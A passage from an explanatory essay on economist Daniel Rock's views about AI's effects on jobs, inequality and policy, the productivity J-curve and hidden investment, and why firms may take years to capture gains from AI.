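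### What worried Rock in 2026

In April 2026 Rock still believed that jobs would survive, but he worried about who would benefit. He told Feedforward that if machine intelligence became extremely cheap in three or four years, it might work best alongside the most capable people, just as clever people do better work together. He called this "a recipe for a smaller group kind of agglomerating and running away" rather than for shared prosperity.

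He was also concerned that becoming an expert would take too long. The economist Ben Jones has described a "burden of knowledge", in which newcomers have to study longer before they can add anything as the knowledge in a field grows. If AI speeds up discovery, there will be even more to learn. Rock doesn't think adding more years of school can be the answer. He wants "buses to the frontier", his term for tools and training that make people experts quickly, and higher pay and status for teachers. He admitted he had no concrete plan for the buses. Without one, he said, a smaller share of people might be able to take part in the knowledge economy, and inequality would keep growing as it has for the past 30 or 40 years.

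Rock also worried that AI companies might stop trying to improve the existing economy and build a separate one, which might trade with it. He thought this could "get dystopian kind of quickly" if AI moved too fast. Even people who kept their jobs in the old economy could see most of the growth happen elsewhere. Rock raised this as a closing thought and gave no probability.

### Help for workers and rules for AI

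Rock's views on labour policy follow from his doubts about labels. In September 2024 he told Knowledge at Wharton that governments should help displaced workers "no matter what the reason was", although he expected few to lose their jobs to automation. This approach would avoid the need to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, which even economists with payroll records find difficult. He mentioned recent studies of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Amodei, whose forecasts are very different from Rock's, also called for wage insurance in June 2026, along with a universal basic income. However, wage insurance would do little for people who can't find a new job or for graduates who never got a first one.

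Rock told Benzell and Fradkin in 2025 that he didn't want aggressive regulation of AI itself and saw no reason for a six-month pause in development. He accepted that developers should reduce risks such as bias, but he disliked requiring companies to register with or report to the government, because compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups and can leave a few large firms in control. He acknowledged that he was "shopping his book", since he runs a start-up himself. He would accept stricter rules from elected politicians if they took the harm to competition into account.

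Biology was the main exception to Rock's calm. He fears that somebody could use a powerful model to make a dangerous virus, and he pointed to how much damage COVID had done. He also worries that technology keeps making individuals more powerful, and that governments will respond with more surveillance and control. He did not say how to prevent biological misuse. His dislike of reporting requirements makes this harder, because such rules are one way a government can learn that a model can help make a virus before somebody uses it that way.

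## Why Rock expects the gains to take years

Rock expects most of the gains from AI to arrive slowly. He was studying this delay before ChatGPT existed, because economists had already seen impressive technology coincide with disappointing productivity. In the late 1980s, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth also slowed after 2004. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher by the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995 to 2004 pace.

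### Four explanations for the missing productivity

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, sorted the possible explanations into four groups. Rock went through them in his February 2025 podcast for Knowledge at Wharton:

- False hopes: the technology just isn't that important. Rock associates this view with the economist Robert Gordon. He thinks it is a consistent position early on, but that people who hold it must change their minds once benefits appear, as he believes AI's are starting to.
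- Mismeasurement: the gains are real but the statistics miss them, for instance because Google charges nothing for a search. (Many of Rock's MBA students would rather have search than indoor plumbing.) But to explain a slowdown, measurement must have got worse, and Rock says Syverson's work largely rules that out until about 2017.
- Gains captured by a few: Rock accepts that this happens, but says the amounts would have to be enormous to cancel out the expected benefits.
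- Implementation lags: companies need years to train people, reorganise and build whatever else the technology requires. Rock favours this explanation, and warns against confusing "a clear view for a short walk".

Concentrated gains alone are a weak explanation, because a billionaire's income counts towards GDP like anyone else's. The gains would disappear from the total only if companies also wasted a great deal of money fighting over them.

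If the gains take years to appear, both the optimists and the statistics can be right. But the delay also makes this explanation hard to test, because a useful technology and an overhyped one can look the same for years. Rock therefore needs independent evidence that companies are building something valuable in the meantime.

### The productivity J-curve

Training staff, redesigning processes and collecting data cost money now and pay off later, so economists regard them as investments. Official statistics mostly miss what these investments create, so a company that invests heavily in them looks less productive than it is.

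Suppose a firm that can produce 100 units a year diverts a tenth of its effort to building new processes, so it sells only 90 that year. From then on, the processes add as much output as 10 extra units of labour and equipment would, and the firm sells 110 a year.

| Stage | Units sold | Hidden investment | Visible inputs | Hidden inputs | Measured productivity | Productivity with hidden items counted |
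|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Building | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 110 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 22%, although it never changes when everything is counted. The investment was still worthwhile because the firm gave up 10 units once and gets 10 more every year for as long as the processes last.

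In a whole economy, some companies are building while others harvest. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that the error in the statistics depends on how fast hidden investment is growing compared with the stock of hidden capital. If visible output and inputs are flat, this is roughly:

understatement of productivity growth = (*a* × growth of hidden investment) − (*b* × growth of hidden capital)

Here *a* is hidden investment's share of output and *b* is hidden capital's share of inputs. Suppose both are 5%. If hidden investment grows by 20% a year and hidden capital by 8%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. If hidden investment growth later drops to 2% while hidden capital grows by 10%, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.4 points. The errors cancel when both grow at the same rate, so the J-curve matters mainly when companies speed up or slow down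 their hidden investment. Fradkin made much the same point to Rock.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied their method to American data. They estimated that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher than the official measure once they included hidden assets related to computer hardware and software. This gap in the level of productivity built up over many years. It concerns ordinary computing, so it is evidence about how such technologies behave, not an estimate of AI's effect.

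Rock described the result as good news and bad news. Productivity was higher than people had thought, but the slowdown from 2005 was even bigger, because companies were building hidden assets back then too. The J-curve is a reason to expect delayed gains from a new technology, but by Rock's account it doesn't explain away the slowdown that led economists to look for hidden assets.

In 2025, Rock said AI was in the "hard work investment stage" and nowhere near the harvest. He did not think the statistics were hiding an AI boom, and said measured GDP was only "very modestly" too low. Most of the spending so far had gone into data centres and chips, which have clear prices. Evans (2026) reported in May that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026, up from close to $400 billion in 2025.

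The hidden investment is the work their customers have to do, such as deciding who is responsible when a model produces false information. Rock thought companies had barely started on this. When Benzell asked how much was still to come, Rock said he didn't know "how deep the well goes" but that it might be quite a lot.

He had no evidence that governments should subsidise such investment, but he thought central banks might want to know about it, because an economy that is building hidden assets can look as if it is in recession when it is doing quite well.

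### Whether stock prices can measure hidden assets

Companies can't sell a small piece of their digital culture to find out what it's worth, so Rock and his co-authors infer the value of hidden assets from the stock market. If a dollar of research spending goes with $1.10 of market value, they attribute the extra ten cents to assets that accompany the research. The difference is much larger for information technology. Rock said that each dollar of it goes with $4 to $12 of market value, and that this range has been oddly stable for 20 years. Investors wouldn't pay $12 for a dollar's worth of computers, so they must be paying for something else the company has.

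Fradkin objected that market power might explain the companies' value. He said companies become valuable because they expect to face weak competition later, not just because they invest. He considered the statistical problems with this method "fatal". Benzell gave the example of a market with room for only one social media platform, in which the winner was simply the first to claim it.

Rock replied, following the economist Tim Bresnahan, that the ability to earn monopoly profits is an asset too, so the disagreement is only about interpretation. He doesn't claim that spending another dollar on computers would raise a company's value by $12. He uses the figures to show that hidden assets are worth something, but less than a thousand times as much as the visible ones.

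Monopoly profits are worth as much to an investor as any others, which is a good defence of the method for valuing companies but a weaker one for measuring productivity. The J-curve depends on companies giving up output today to build something. A company that got lucky and entered its market first gave up very little, so counting its market value as investment would add output to GDP that nobody produced. The 15.9% estimate is probably too high to the extent that market power explains the stock prices behind it.

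Rock also admits that the stock market is becoming a less useful measure because fewer companies are public. He would like much more complete data, including the prices paid for whole software firms. He told Knowledge at Wharton that much of the value of companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft lies in the investments their customers make. If so, an insurer may do the hard work of reorganising while part of the value shows up in its supplier's share price.

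### What slows companies down

Rock says companies that want to build their own AI capabilities are short of talent, data or computing power. These shortages are hard to fix quickly because each technology builds on an earlier one. A company that is good at AI was probably good at data science before that, and at cloud computing before that. He thinks this partly explains why AI was so concentrated in a few firms in early 2025. In his research, he counts how many people with AI skills each company hires, assuming that a company hiring them is also building the other things they need.

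His favourite historical comparison comes from Paul David's paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one giant engine, which drove all the machines through belts and pulleys. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained only a little. Over the next few decades they learned to give each machine its own small motor, which let them redesign how the factory worked.

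Rock sees large companies making a similar change. A central technology department used to build software for everyone else. An expert in another department would send a request, wait three weeks and get back something that didn't fit. With AI, the expert and an experienced developer can build it together. He told Feedforward that a session with Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had perhaps influenced him most on this. If everyone can write software, a company soon has a lot of insecure programs that nobody maintains. The fund dealt with this by moving engineers into its other departments.

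The comparison has limits. Rock says software developers got large benefits from AI quickly, without changing much about how they work. He also told Feedforward that companies which spread their engineers out well make enormous gains "even without changing too much else". That suggests companies may need less time to reorganize around AI than factories needed to reorganize around electricity, at least for some kinds of work.

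Even inside companies that have adopted AI, most people use it fairly little. In every company Rock looks at, the top 10% of users account for roughly half of all usage, so on average they use it nine times as much as their colleagues. He says this can't last, because other people will copy what works. If everyone caught up with the heaviest users, usage would grow fivefold. But some of the heaviest users may have jobs that suit AI better, in which case their colleagues will never catch up and wouldn't gain much by trying.

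New companies can avoid some of these problems by organising themselves around AI from the start. Fradkin expects much of the growth to come from them. Rock agrees, but sees this as another cause of delay because new companies start small. If a company with 1% of a market doubled its share every two years, it would take a decade to reach 32%.

Rapid progress in AI can itself make companies wait. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton that redesigning a whole system is hard when things are moving quickly and managers don't feel they are "standing on solid ground".

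### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Computer scientists tend to find Rock too pessimistic about what AI models will do in the long run, while economists more often think he overestimates them. Views in the wider debate range from Gordon's scepticism and Acemoglu's low growth estimate to the belief that AI will build much of what companies need to use it.

Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave a version of this argument to Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school. He said AI can't fix a leaky sink without a good robot, but people could ask AI to help design that robot. After perhaps a decade of improvements, AI and robots together might do everything a human can, and in standard growth models that makes growth explode. On Epoch AI's podcast about AI in 2040, a speaker from the research group said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks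 had not appeared.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios aren't predictions, but they show how much the economic effects depend on how quickly AI takes over work.

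Rock accepts part of the case for rapid change. He advises companies to use AI to write the software that makes AI more useful, a process he calls "totally recursive." But when Benzell pressed him on whether LLMs could therefore close the gap between what they can do alone and what they can do with added software, Rock said companies also have to change their business practices. Even if researchers stopped improving the models today, he said, companies would need quite a while to put them to their best use.

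This last claim is plausible, but it shows only that companies have a backlog. Better models might help them clear it faster by documenting processes, moving data between old systems or training staff. The disagreement is about how much of the remaining work consists of tasks like these, and how much requires people to agree on who does what and who takes the blame for mistakes. Rock's position is strongest for work that requires this kind of agreement and weakest for new companies, which have fewer old habits to change.

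In 2025 Rock thought the changes would probably take "a few decades". In April 2026 Brynjolfsson, his former adviser, who wrote the J-curve paper with him, accepted that new technologies sometimes take decades to raise productivity but said, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time."

### How Rock's outlook changed

In September 2024, Rock told Knowledge at Wharton that job losses shouldn't be "our operating model". He added that where LLMs needed extra software, retraining and new management, the effect on the labour market would "take a while", even if the potential was high. In 2025 he still emphasised the years of investment ahead.

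By spring 2026 he sounded more expectant, telling the New York Times reporter Ben Casselman that AI had not yet hit the labour market or radically changed corporate productivity, "but I think it's coming" (*Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, reprinted in the Oman Observer, 2026).

When Davidson suggested that Rock seemed less certain than he had been a year earlier, Rock agreed. AI agents were a large part of the reason. Rock told Feedforward that a year earlier he had mostly been writing code with a single agent. When the programmer Steve Yegge predicted that people would soon run fleets of them, Rock thought the idea was cool but that nobody worked that way. The first such system appeared six to eight months later.

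Rock still expected delays, however. In late April 2026 he talked to Faster, Please! about the J-curve and the bottlenecks that slow adoption, and he told Feedforward that there were "tons of bottlenecks everywhere". He had held back himself, following Yegge's own advice not to use the fleet system, and security worries had kept him from fully adopting another new kind of agent. He had also become more worried about politics. He said that many Americans hate AI, and he feared that the political fight over it would make it harder for people and companies to learn to use it.

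### What the early evidence can test

Figures on how many companies use AI fit almost any view. According to Casselman's April 2026 article in the Oman Observer, nearly one in five American companies told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and in some industries the rate was twice as high. A sceptic can say that companies are trying out a fashionable product, Rock can say that they are starting to invest, and someone who expects rapid change can point to signs that AI is spreading faster than earlier inventions did.

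Workers reported using AI at even higher rates than companies. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a company with thousands of workers counts only once in the company rate. But the gap may partly reflect workers trying AI on their own initiative. That would fit Rock's account, since people can start using a chatbot long before their employer reorganises around it.

Sales of AI are a slightly better test. Evans reported that the big technology companies' AI revenue grew dramatically in the first quarter of 2026, which is evidence of demand. But this growth doesn't help to choose between Rock and Gordon, because the revenue is a cost to customers, who would pay it whether they were in the investment stage or wasting their money.

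National statistics are no more decisive. Casselman wrote that AI had not yet had a big impact on them, which would be true if its lasting effect were small or if its effects were long delayed. It might also be true just before a boom.

Earlier technologies offer better evidence that organisations themselves can cause long delays. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale University, told Casselman that many hospitals kept patients' records on paper for decades after they could have digitised them. This supports Rock's view that companies don't always adopt a technology as soon as it works. Gimbel's other example, videoconferencing, had also existed for years, but companies adopted it quickly when the pandemic forced them to. New competitors built around AI might put companies under similar pressure.

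Some changes may also come well before Rock's few decades are up. Casselman cited a Boston Consulting Group report in which researchers estimated that AI would "reshape" more than half of American jobs within two to three years but replace far fewer. Greg Emerson, its lead author, said that companies were replacing whole jobs much more slowly "because the implementation is harder". The estimate is a forecast from a firm that advises companies on such changes, so it is weak evidence about timing. But if it is right, AI will change how most Americans work long before companies have finished reorganising.
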